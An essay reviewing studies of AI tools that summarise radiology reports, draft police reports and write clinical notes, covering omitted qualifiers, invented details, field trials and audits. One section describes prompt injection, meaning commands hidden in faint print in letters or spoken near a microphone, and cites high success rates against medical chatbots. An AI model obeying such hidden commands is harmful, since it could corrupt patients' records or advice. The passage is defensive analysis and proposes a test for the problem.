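A radiologist's report on a scan includes an "impression", a short list of conclusions written for other doctors. US law now gives patients access to these reports, but many struggle to understand them. A language model could help by rewriting the impression in everyday language. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the meaning these rewrites preserve.

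The researchers took 13,801 CT and MRI reports from three public collections and built a dictionary of 247 medical terms, each with replacements that would change a report's meaning. "Mild" could become "severe", for example, and "adenoma", a benign growth, could become "adenocarcinoma", a cancer. A program made one swap in the lightest version of each report, up to four in the next and up to 16 in the heaviest. In other versions it deleted whole conclusions, starting with those that contained the most medical terms.

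A model passed if its summary matched the altered report. One original report described "mild" thickening of the gallbladder wall with "no evidence" of inflammation. The altered version called the thickening "severe" and said the radiologist "cannot exclude" inflammation. A passing summary told the patient that the thickening was severe and that inflammation could not be ruled out.

Six models summarised 300 of the reports, once with a one-sentence prompt and once with a detailed one. They were GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's medical model MedGemma, two versions of Meta's Llama and a small Qwen model. The researchers ran them between June and October 2025, so all six are now old. GPT-5 then listed the condition, location, severity and certainty of each finding in the original and altered reports, and used the lists to score 18,000 summaries.

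GPT-5-mini did best. When the program had swapped terms, GPT-5-mini's summaries kept all the unaltered facts about 85% of the time, against 70–76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less than 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. GPT-5-mini added something unsupported in 28–30% of its summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35–36% and the two small models in more than 60%. Deleted conclusions caused less trouble, as one would expect, because a model can leave out a missing conclusion but has to carry a swapped term into its summary.

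Across reports with one to 16 swaps, GPT-5-mini's summaries reflected every swap only 39–40% of the time. For the four kinds of term in the table below, GPT-5-mini missed 18% of swaps. If each swap independently had an 82% chance of reaching the summary, every swap would reach it 82% of the time for reports with one swap, 45% for those with four and 4% for those with 16. These three rates average 44%, close to the actual result. The more swaps a report contains, the more likely its summary is therefore to miss at least one, just as a recording with several ambiguous phrases is more likely to be misread somewhere.

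The models lost some kinds of word much more often than others.

| Swapped term | Missed by GPT-5-mini | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the body | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Severity and other descriptions | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Disease | 8.1% | 11.7% |

Swaps involving the word "suspicious", which can warn of cancer, were among those the models missed most often. GPT-5-mini missed 24 of the 46, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 27. GPT-5-mini also missed 27% of swaps involving "adjacent".

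Paschali and colleagues attribute the pattern to paraphrasing, which requires a model to preserve small qualifying words while changing everything around them. Grammar probably contributes too, because a sentence about a disease has to name the disease but can leave out its severity. In one report, the program changed swollen lymph nodes from "mild" to "marked", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung". That description is true of both versions, and a patient cannot tell that a word is missing. Everyday English also has fewer terms for degrees of doubt than radiology does, so "probable", "suspicious" and "cannot exclude" can all become "may".

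The detailed prompt told the models to avoid needlessly alarming language, which could encourage them to drop a word like "marked". Swaps reached the summary slightly less often with that prompt (odds ratio 0.84). But the models also dropped these words when given a one-sentence prompt that didn't mention alarm, so the instruction explains only a little of the problem.

The counting method may also explain some of it. A program recorded a miss when a swapped term did not appear in GPT-5's list of differences between the two summaries. It could therefore count a miss when a summary correctly put an anatomical term into plain English and GPT-5 listed the plain words. But GPT-5 was given the list of swaps, so it may have reported some that a patient would never have noticed. Disease names were still among the least-missed terms when MedGemma was the judge.

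Two radiologists in training scored 105 of the summaries as a check on GPT-5. Their agreement was measured by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question, two people who answered at random but said yes at the same rate would score about 0.5. The radiologists scored 0.54 on whether a summary kept the unaltered facts, 0.50 on certainty and 0.46 on unsupported additions. GPT-5 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but this does little to validate its scores because their own agreement was close to chance. They agreed more on whether the summary reflected the swaps, scoring 0.61 on a question with a three-point scale, where chance would give about 0.33. The results on swaps are therefore more reliable than the rates for unsupported additions.

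Those rates may well be too low. At least two of the three judges found an addition in 66 of the 105 summaries, all by GPT-5-mini. If GPT-5 flagged 30% of this sample, as it did in the main test, the radiologists must have agreed on additions in at least 34 summaries that GPT-5 did not flag. Of 100 additions in those 66 summaries, 45 were recommendations for follow-up that the report had not mentioned, and only two were invented diseases. The swaps may not have caused these additions, because the researchers did not score summaries of unaltered reports, and a model that tends to recommend follow-up would probably do so for those reports too.

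### Variation between runs

Paschali and colleagues ran each prompt once, at settings that let the wording vary, so some differences between the summaries of an original and an altered report could be due to chance. Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, measured how large such differences can be. They had three models each summarise 32 news stories, 32 medical papers and 32 judgments of India's Supreme Court, repeating the same prompt 100 times per document, which gave 28,800 summaries.

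Two automated metrics scored each summary from 0 to 1. BERTScore measures how close its meaning is to that of a human-written summary, and AlignScore measures how well the source document supports it. The researchers defined a document's stability as 1 minus the gap between its summaries' highest and lowest scores, so identical scores give a stability of 1. A model's stability was that of its least stable document.

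For news stories, the three models' stability on AlignScore was between 0.002 and 0.010. Each model had at least one story for which one summary scored almost 1 and another almost 0. Stability was higher for medical papers (0.09 to 0.43) and judgments (0.16 to 0.27). BERTScore was steadier, at 0.39 to 0.80 across all three kinds of document, which can happen when a summary's facts change but its subject and wording stay similar.

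This definition picks out the worst case, since two odd summaries out of 3,200 can decide the result. For one news story that Bhatnagar and colleagues examine in detail, two randomly chosen Gemma 3 summaries differed in AlignScore by 0.33 on average, which is still large. Some of that difference may come from AlignScore itself, which the researchers say needs more investigation. The three models were also very small by current standards, with three or four billion parameters, and ran at their default settings. A police report tool with a better model and a low temperature should vary less. An officer who dislikes one draft and generates another should still check the second from the beginning, because the facts may have changed along with the wording.

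### Rambling accounts

Real patients wander off the subject, exaggerate and use their own words for symptoms. For *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn lists of symptoms into 3,600 sets of patient accounts. Each set describes the same symptoms three times, with no noise, medium noise and heavy noise. In one clean account, a patient reports sensitive skin and dents in the nails. In the noisier version, the patient tells a story about a childhood sunburn at the beach before returning to the nails.

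The design would suit a test of summarising, because all three accounts in a set should lead to the same list of current complaints. Any difference between the notes would come from the rambling or from chance. A tool that recorded the old sunburn as a new one would be repeating the frog error with written input. But the researchers used the accounts to test diagnosis, and they tested BERT and T5 models, which are much smaller and older than those in drafting tools. Their results are therefore weak evidence of whether a current scribe would leave out the old sunburn.

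The accounts may also be easier than real ones. One of them includes the stage direction "(chuckles)", which a patient writing to a doctor probably wouldn't add. A model imitating a confused person starts from a clear list of symptoms and tends to mention all of them somewhere, whereas a real patient may forget the important one.

### One model's notes as another model's input

Once AI tools draft many hospital notes, other AI tools will summarise records that AI partly wrote. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested what happens when one of those notes contains a diagnosis the patient's doctors had not considered.

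The researchers took the records of 300 hospital admissions that predate language models. For each test, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 rephrased a passage in one note without changing its meaning, then made a second version by adding a new diagnosis, worded as a possibility. A second model read the whole record with each version and wrote a summary of the hospital stay. If only the summary of the second version mentioned the diagnosis, the researchers counted it as having spread.

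The main summarising model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, repeated 25% of planted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16% of those that rarely do. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31%. The models almost always kept the word "possible" or a similar qualifier, and presented the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases.

Overall quality scores did not detect the problem. Liu and colleagues compared the summaries on similarity to the doctor's summary and on a model's ratings of accuracy, coverage and general quality. Only two of 70 comparisons showed a change distinguishable from zero, and both changes were very small. With 95% intervals, chance alone would produce three or four such changes. The larger Gemma 4 model repeated 31% of the related diagnoses in its summaries, yet its accuracy rating fell by only 0.02 on a five-point scale.

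Suppose each summary makes 40 statements and one summary in four contains the planted diagnosis. The share of bad statements then rises by about 0.6 percentage points, which ordinary variation between summaries would hide. The researchers found the diagnosis because they knew its name and searched for it, but a hospital would not know what to search for.

A doctor on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the AI judge on 22. The doctor thought only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses were truly unsupported and most of the others were reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 appeared in the summary, and five of those seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The team had deliberately picked equal numbers of diagnoses that did and did not spread to the summary, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often this happens.

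It is debatable whether the second model did anything wrong, because its prompt told it to write only from the notes and not to state a possibility as fact, and it followed both instructions. The two models with the highest accuracy ratings repeated the most planted diagnoses, and the model with the lowest rating repeated the fewest related ones. A careless summariser omits planted diagnoses for the same reason it omits real ones. It is better to catch the error when a doctor signs the first note, since later readers have no reason to doubt the note.

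Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of accumulating AI-written summaries in a record. They inserted summaries until these made up half of the text, then compared the results with those from records padded to the same length with copied snippets of human notes or with boilerplate. The accuracy rating of the final summary was 0.43 to 0.47 points lower with the AI text. To check whether the AI's style was responsible, they had the model rewrite the copied human notes in its own words. This made almost no difference, so the cause must be the content of the AI summaries. Final summaries based on them were longer and contained more claims that were absent from the doctor's version. The quality scores therefore reflected a slight general decline but did not register an individual false lead that could send a patient for tests.

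### False details in the source

Unlike the radiology test, which a model passed by repeating the altered fact, a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine* counted repetition as a failure. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, gave six models 300 short clinical cases, each with one made-up detail, such as a test, symptom or disease that does not exist. Without a warning, the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in up to 83% of cases (Medical Economics, 2025). A short caution in the prompt cut the errors nearly in half, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Chatbots Often Spread Medical Falsehoods, Study Finds* (2025). Half of 83% is still more than 40%, so a warning alone would not make the worst of these models safe. Mount Sinai's statement, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, calls for tools that can spot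 dubious input and for continued human oversight.

A drafting tool is sometimes right to repeat a false detail. If a patient says she has had a test that does not exist, the note should record that she said so, ideally with a flag. The tool should not elaborate by explaining what the imaginary test measures or writing that the result was normal. Similarly, if speech recognition mishears a drug name and produces one that belongs to no medicine, the tool should copy the name and mark it as doubtful. Adding what the drug is for makes the error look like something the doctor said.

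In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, the same group then added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. One summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, across more than 3.4 million prompts, 20 models accepted the false advice in 46.1% of discharge summaries but only 8.9% of Reddit posts. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of all the false statements, and some small models accepted more than 60%. The University of Nebraska Medical Center also gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions only nine models and more than a million prompts.

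Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that whether these models accept a claim depends more on how it is written than on whether it is correct. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% doesn't prove this, because the false claims differed as well as the style. The Reddit posts contained common health myths, and the models' training data probably includes many debunkings of them. Better evidence comes from prompts that added a line of support to the false claim. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when the line said that many people believed the claim, but rose when it said that a senior clinician agreed. The rise matters for tools that summarise hospital letters, because senior clinicians write most of that text.

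According to Science-Based Medicine, the researchers in that study asked the models whether the recommendation was medically correct, and did not ask them to write summaries. A model that rejects cold milk when asked about it may still copy the advice into a summary, just as the models that Su and Cardie tested could recognise ambiguity but rarely mentioned it unprompted. The rate for summaries could therefore be higher than 46%.

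*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) describes a related test run in May and June 2026. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, each answered 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something invented, such as a brand of brace. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained something unsupported, but only 13.0% contained an error that the researchers thought could change a patient's treatment. Most of the rest had faults such as a reference that the researchers' software could not verify.

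The overall figures understate how often the models failed to spot invented things. In 98 answers, a model described a nonexistent appliance at length and without hedging. All 98 were among the 225 answers to trick questions, so the rate on those questions was 44%. The coding rules also confined most of the errors that could affect treatment to the trick questions, so the rate of such errors there could be as high as 29%. Models were still elaborating on invented details in mid-2026, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were already old then and stronger models have since replaced the others, so these results are not a good guide to what the best current models would do.

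### Instructions hidden in a document

A document can also contain a command meant for the software that will summarise it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A patient who wants a particular drug, or a claimant in a legal dispute, could hide such a command in a letter, in print too small or faint for a person to notice. The model would receive it as ordinary text. Someone could also speak the command, because a transcript includes whatever anyone says near the microphone.

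Language models are vulnerable because the vendor's instructions and the document reach them as a single piece of text. Markers show where the document begins, and training teaches a model to give the vendor's instructions more weight, but unusual wording can defeat that training. Most business software avoids the problem by storing data in fields that it never runs as commands. A summarising tool can't ignore everything in a document that looks like an instruction, because medical letters contain many real ones that belong in the summary, such as "Please repeat the blood test in two weeks". The model has to distinguish that request, which is meant for the patient's doctor, from a sentence in the same letter that is meant for the model.

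The best available figures come from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, which describes simulated conversations between patients and three commercial models. The injected instructions worked in 102 of 108 trials, or 94.4%. They worked every time on two of the models, and in 30 of 36 trials on the third. In the 36 trials with the most dangerous goals, such as getting a model to recommend a drug that can harm an unborn child, they worked 33 times. Some of the injections were tailored to the patient, and others cited invented research.

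There seems to be no comparable published rate for tools that draft or summarise records, and 94% is a poor estimate of it. A chatbot is meant to recommend something, so an attacker only has to change the recommendation. A summary that suddenly recommended a dangerous drug would look odd to the doctor who had seen the patient. A command to leave something out is more worrying because an omission leaves no trace. Scribes also omit things anyway, so a doctor who noticed a missing allergy would probably put it down to ordinary error.

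A hospital could test for this cheaply by summarising the same letters many times, with and without a harmless hidden instruction, such as one to leave out the patient's job, and comparing how often the summaries omit the job. The version without the instruction is essential because the tool will sometimes leave out the job on its own.

### Whether artificial input predicts real failures

The best argument for these tests is that a model processes a sentence the same way whether a program or a radiologist wrote it. If a program changes "mild thickening" to "severe thickening", a radiologist might well have written the new sentence about another patient. A model that omits "severe" when summarising the altered report will probably also omit it when summarising the other patient's report. Altered reports also let testers know exactly what a summary should contain, unlike ordinary reports.

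The best argument against adversarial tests is that planted details often lack the support that real facts get from the rest of the record. If a patient is seriously ill, several notes will mention it and the treatment will fit. A planted detail usually appears once, and the surrounding text may contradict it, so leaving it out of a summary may be reasonable. A report with 16 swapped terms may make no sense, in which case no summary of it can be right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their test, where about 95% of the planted diagnoses used the exact title from a coding system, which is not how doctors usually write. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, judges several implausible for reasons that include intentional misrepresentation and a mismatch with how clinicians work.

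The objection is strong against heavily altered reports and invented diseases, but weak against a single change of severity or certainty, because the resulting report is still normal. The finding that models lose words for severity and certainty is therefore the most likely to hold for real records.

How often a difficulty occurs matters as much as how often a model fails on it. Allaf and Ozcan warn that their rates do not describe everyday use, because almost half of their questions contained a trap. If one discharge summary in 100 contained false advice and a model passed on 46% of it, about one AI summary in 200 would repeat false advice. Almost every radiology report says where a finding is, how bad it is or how sure the radiologist is, so missing a fifth of those words would affect far more patients than the 83% failure rate on imaginary diseases.

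Hospitals could use reports that radiologists have already corrected to check whether artificial tests predict real failures. When a dictation error drops a "no" and the radiologist later restores it, the two versions form a minimal pair with a real mistake in it. If the models that miss the most artificial swaps also miss the most of these corrections, the artificial tests are a useful guide.

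## Field trials and interviews with police officers and social workers

Researchers who study drafting tools in daily work have no correct record of a call, written in advance, to check the draft against. They mostly time the officers, ask them what they had to correct, or have supervisors rate the reports.

### A randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI-assisted police reports. The researchers assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, and timed 755 reports from when an officer opened the template to when they submitted it. The tool made no significant difference to the time taken. A second analysis, of 6,084 reports from a full year, also found no significant difference.

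In the main estimate, AI-assisted reports were about 30 minutes faster, with a margin of error of almost 80 minutes either way because some reports stayed open for many hours. Without the longest 5% of reports, the AI-assisted ones were about three minutes slower, give or take seven. These figures are consistent with a small time saving, but not with the 82% that Axon had advertised. The department decided not to buy the tool. Adams told Just Science that Draft One alone would have taken about 11% of the department's budget after payroll.

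Draft One produces its text within minutes, but Matthew Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant and one of the researchers, believes that officers then spent time verifying and correcting the drafts, and that they still had to enter data the tool couldn't handle, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*. Officers had to correct false statements and add missing facts, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, a Turkish news report on Axon's tools. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts had reduced the time saved, EFF reports.

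The Manchester researchers measured only time, not the errors that officers corrected or missed. The result is therefore consistent with a tool that makes many mistakes or one that makes few but leaves officers with just as much data entry. The officers had also just finished training with repeated reminders to check every draft. After two years of using the tool, they might be quicker and less careful.

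### What officers had to correct

A pilot in Hertfordshire, England, provides a much better record of the corrections. Police there tried the first version of ADA, the tool that invented a woman's brown hair, on video calls with victims of domestic abuse. ADA drafted a witness statement from the call's audio, an officer checked it, and the witness signed it. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) is based on interviews with people involved in the pilot, a log of the tool's errors, and a comparison of its statements with ones that officers had written.

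Some early errors were easy to spot. The tool picked up background noise, replaced swear words with asterisks and inserted random words, including the name of Akhilesh Yadav, an Indian politician. The developers fixed these faults quickly, but their changes to the code caused new ones.

Other inventions were more plausible. One draft put a threat at around 18:00, although the witness hadn't given a time. Another described a man as tall and stocky with a known history of violence, none of which was in the interview. A third added clear weather and an unobstructed view of two people outside a house, though the witness hadn't mentioned the weather or the view.

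Police in England often ask witnesses how well they could see, because courts treat identifications made in poor conditions with caution. As with the brown hair, the model probably added what such statements usually contain. This could do serious harm in court if a defence lawyer argued that the witness couldn't see properly, because the signed statement would already contain an answer the witness never gave.

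ADA also included irrelevant details in statements, such as a victim's mention of a new partner who had nothing to do with the offence. It scrambled the order of events when it tried to group offences together, so officers had to rebuild the timeline by hand. They also had to remove words that the witness would never have used, such as "insidious", because a mismatch with how the witness speaks at trial could cast doubt on an accurate statement.

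Walley and Glasspoole-Bird print parts of one AI draft beside an officer's statement from the same interview. In the officer's statement, a man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during an emergency call. In ADA's draft, he took the phone and disconnected the call. The evaluation does not establish which version is correct, and the officer may have made the error.

The same extracts differ on a more serious point, which the evaluation doesn't discuss. ADA wrote that the man had attempted to strangle the victim. The officer wrote that the man had pinned the victim down with his hands around the neck but hadn't squeezed. In both versions the victim could breathe, so a careful reader would probably understand the event in a similar way. But strangulation is a separate offence in England and Wales, and a busy reader who sees the word may assume that the victim used it.

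Officers said that not having to type notes let them look at the victim and think about the next question, and one with dyslexia reported a "huge" time saving. Those who already wrote well gained less, and some said that fixing a draft about a complicated case took longer than writing the statement themselves. On average, incidents took 18.5 minutes longer with ADA, although there were too few to measure the effect reliably. Invented details became rarer as the developers improved the tool, although the log includes only errors that someone noticed. A second version was ready for testing by March 2025.

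The Lafayette Police Department in the US spent seven months testing Form One, another Axon product, which fills in report forms from body-camera footage. Most of the reported problems involved names and number plates. According to officers' emails quoted in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*, Form One struggled with both even when they were stated clearly in the footage. A language model can't use context to work out the digits on a number plate. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. According to DonanımHaber, Axon replied that Form One was still in early access, that it was using the feedback to improve the product, and that an officer approves every report.

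DonanımHaber also reports that prosecutors in King County, Washington, have said they will not accept AI-assisted police reports. Their reasons include mixed-up witness names and officers whom the software placed at scenes they hadn't attended. An officer who was at the scene should easily catch the second error, but a prosecutor reading the report cannot.

Truleo, a rival to Draft One, can turn an officer's voicemail into a report. This should keep film dialogue and overlapping voices out of the input. The software can still mistranscribe the officer's words or add to them, and nobody can check for that later without the voicemail.

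In November 2026, an Arizona court commissioner released a driver arrested on suspicion of drink-driving after being unable to tell which allegations the trooper had written and which the software had, according to ABC15. The trooper had written the report with Truleo, and a notice on it said that all the facts came from the officer's own account, but the court didn't have that account. The case shows that a drafting tool can weaken even an accurate report if the original input is missing, though it doesn't show that this report was wrong.

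### Blind ratings by experienced supervisors

Prosecutors and judges read the report after the officer has edited it, so errors in a raw draft matter only if the officer doesn't remove them. For *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (2026), Adams and other researchers took 80 reports from a randomised trial, presumably the one in Manchester, and had 92 police supervisors from across the US rate them. All the supervisors were sergeants or above, and on average they had been responsible for approving reports for almost 22 years. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports, according to the ACLU, but the supervisors didn't know which.

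The supervisors produced 354 ratings, or between four and five per report. They rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). The estimated drop would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The composite score, which combines the separate measures, did not differ reliably between the groups. The supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group.

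They also couldn't tell which reports had involved AI. Their guesses had an AUC of 0.50, where 1 means perfect sorting and 0.50 is no better than chance. But measurements showed that the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read, as the AI drafts in Hertfordshire were.

The accuracy score measures how accurate a report seemed. The supervisors didn't compare the reports with the recordings, so they had no direct way to know whether a sentence was true. A report containing the false threat from the Australian test might have scored well, because the threat was specific and fitted a case about a hidden gun. A stiff phrase or a missing observation could also make a true account seem doubtful. The ratings still have some value, since someone who has read police reports for 22 years may notice a contradiction or a gap that other readers would miss.

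The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The researchers tested six measures. If AI made no difference to any of them and the measures were independent, the probability of at least one p-value of 0.038 or lower would be 1 − 0.962^6, or about 21%. This matters less if the researchers had singled out accuracy before they saw the ratings, and most people would choose that measure.

All six estimates were lower for the AI-assisted reports, which the researchers offer as further evidence (p = 0.031). That is the chance of six coins all landing the same way up, 2 × 0.5^6. But this calculation assumes the ratings are independent, and a supervisor irritated by a report may mark it down for clarity, completeness and usefulness all at once. The ACLU also lists only five measures: clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and utility. If the sixth was an overall rating, it partly repeats the others.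 Without it, the chance of all five agreeing is about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold.

The small number of AI-assisted reports is a bigger problem. Those 20 reports received about 89 ratings if the ratings were spread evenly, but five supervisors' criticisms of the same bad report are still evidence about only one report. Three very poor reports could account for most of the drop. With so few reports, the experiment could also easily have missed a real gap of ten percentage points in approval rates, so the matching rates are less reassuring than they look. If the reports came from Manchester, the AI-assisted ones were drafted with a 2024 version of Draft One built on GPT-4, which is now very old.

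Adams and the other researchers point out that police supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from a tool that works only from a transcript, but approved them anyway. The ACLU is less critical, concluding that experienced police managers are not fooled by polished AI writing. This is too generous to the managers, because they approved the AI-assisted reports as often as the others.

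Draft One does not seem to have noticeably improved the reports and may have made them less accurate. A stronger test would give reviewers the recording as well as the report, and use a few hundred AI-assisted reports from several departments.

### Axon's evidence and officers' impressions

Axon's own blind comparison had better results. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Axon, had 24 experts rate 113 pairs of reports, each with one report written using the tool and one without it. The AI-assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

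This is consistent with the supervisors' ratings, because Axon's experts did not score accuracy. A report can use the right terms and tell events in a sensible order but still get an event wrong. Adams said on the Just Science podcast that he had never seen an officer get into trouble under cross-examination over a misspelled word, whereas wrong or missing facts often cause trouble.

The Axon study has the advantage of more AI-assisted reports than the supervisors' study (113 against 20), but it shares the problem of testing multiple measures. With five measures, at least one would have a p-value as low as the 0.019 reported for coherence about 9% of the time by chance alone. Axon chose its experts for their background in equity and inclusion in law enforcement, which qualifies them better to judge neutral language than to spot missing facts.

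Some officers are far more enthusiastic than these figures suggest. An Oklahoma City sergeant told a reporter that a draft about a search for suspects was "100% accurate" and better than anything he could have written (Fortune, 2024). The draft included another officer's remark about the colour of the suspects' car, which the sergeant didn't remember hearing. He couldn't have confirmed that detail from memory, so his assessment rested partly on trust. In Fort Collins, Colorado, whose police supplied the 82% figure in Axon's advertising, officers found the tool worked poorly in the noisy bar district.

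For *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed Manchester's officers after the trial there. Of those who had used Draft One, 48% said it saved them time, although the timings showed no significant saving. Some of them may have been right, since the average could be near zero if some officers saved time and others lost it. Barter attributes this impression to the tool leaving officers with less thinking to do, which feels like saving time.

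Manchester's supervisors also said reports had become better and more complete, whereas the supervisors in the blind study saw no overall improvement. They were different people and may have read different reports, but the most obvious explanation is that the Manchester supervisors knew about the AI and expected it to help.

Axon's claims about time saved seem to depend on officers' impressions. The company told Proof News that Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes per report. Users in the study by Kulkarni and colleagues claimed an average saving of 21.93 minutes, so the 2.2 million figure looks like officers' estimates multiplied by the number of reports. A later claim of about 300,000 hours saved across 600,000 reports comes from customer surveys.

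If officers can misjudge how long a report took, which is easy to measure, their impression that drafts are accurate needs checking too. Police departments rarely check it. In Phoenix, a pilot of Draft One that runs until 31 December 2026 includes units that investigate assaults and family cases. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) lists what the department will measure, including overtime, response times, arrests and the time officers spend writing, but the list doesn't include accuracy. The department could measure it with modest effort by having someone compare 50 signed reports with their recordings.

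### Evidence from social care

Social workers use similar tools to write up visits, meetings and assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, found that 85 local authorities use AI transcription tools for social care, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the British Christian charity CARE. CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, reports that the Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025.

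The most alarming error to emerge is a false warning in official records that someone was having suicidal thoughts. Two of the mechanisms seen in police drafts could cause it. If a mother says "I can't do this any more" about getting three children to school, the tool might treat it as a sign of despair. Or the model might fill in a section on risk because assessments usually have something there, much as ADA added the weather.

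A false warning like this is hard to remove once it is in the file. A social worker who takes over the case a year later can't tell it from a real one, and would be reckless to ignore it. It could influence a decision about whether a parent can cope. But leaving out a real warning could lead to a death, so making the tool less sensitive is not an obvious solution.

Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that many of the social workers were enthusiastic and said the tools saved them time. The Manchester trial is a reason to measure the time saved as well. Social workers may well gain more than patrol officers, because an hour-long home visit produces far more talk to write up than a short police call, and less of social workers' paperwork may be data entry. The Institute criticises current evaluation as "limited and light-touch",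 so neither the benefits nor the errors have been properly tested.

The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that the social workers accepted full responsibility for what the tools wrote but disagreed widely about how reliable the tools were and what human oversight should involve. Two people using the same software may therefore produce records of very different quality if one rereads every line and the other skims. To measure its error rate, an authority would have to sample finished records from many workers, because testing the software alone would miss this difference.

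Interviews with 39 people can reveal kinds of error but can't show how common they are. The interviews also leave out the people described in the records, who are often best placed to notice that a sentence is false. In Hertfordshire, the witness had to read and sign the statement, but a child or an elderly person with dementia may never see the case notes about them.

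## Audits of tools in daily use and why error rates disagree

An audit checks many drafts against their source recordings, which the field trials of police and social work tools rarely did. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial medical scribes on the same 142 consultations. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, but they didn't use its products in the audit.

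Doctors use these scribes every day, but this test used simulated consultations. In 57 of them, British clinicians saw patients played by actors. Another 45 came from a collection of simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, planting traps in 30. Two scribes processed replayed audio. The third received a transcript, which ruled out mishearing, and produced two notes per consultation in different formats. The test produced 565 notes in total, with one consultation yielding a note from only one product.

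### How the auditors found and checked errors

AI models did nearly all the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. Each of the first eleven passes covered one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or an invented examination, and the last covered anything else. The model flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each checked the note against the transcript, with instructions to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible reason to. When their verdicts differed, GPT-5.4 decided. This left 618 findings, about one in ten of those reviewed, across 177 notes (31.3% of the total). Several passes could report the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 separate errors.

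Two clinicians checked samples of the results. A doctor who co-wrote the study reviewed 21 surviving errors mixed with nine that the models had rated important but rejected, without knowing which were which, and upheld 20 of the 21. A clinician with no other part in the study upheld all 12 in a fresh sample.

This is less reassuring because the clinicians also upheld all 13 of the rejected errors they saw. In total, they upheld 45 of 46 items. Perhaps nearly all the rejected errors were real and the strict rules had excluded them, or perhaps clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a flagged mistake. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. Including some false errors, such as an allergy flagged as missing when the note did contain it, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

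### What the scribes got wrong

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note listed a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned in place of the ibuprofen the patient took for period pain.

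Other notes filled gaps, as the Hertfordshire police tool did when it added clear weather to a witness statement. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of those calls, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, but the note still had an examination section describing the rash.

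The test was partly unfair to the scribes because they had no patient record. A scribe connected to a clinic's records would usually have the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. The lower figure still isn't an estimate for a connected scribe, because a patient record might also prevent other errors, such as a wrong medicine.

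The share also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings and 28.3% for the American ones, but 18.3% for the scenarios with planted traps and 13.5% for those without. The British recordings included inaudible names and telephone calls, which may explain why their share was higher than that of the scenarios with planted traps.

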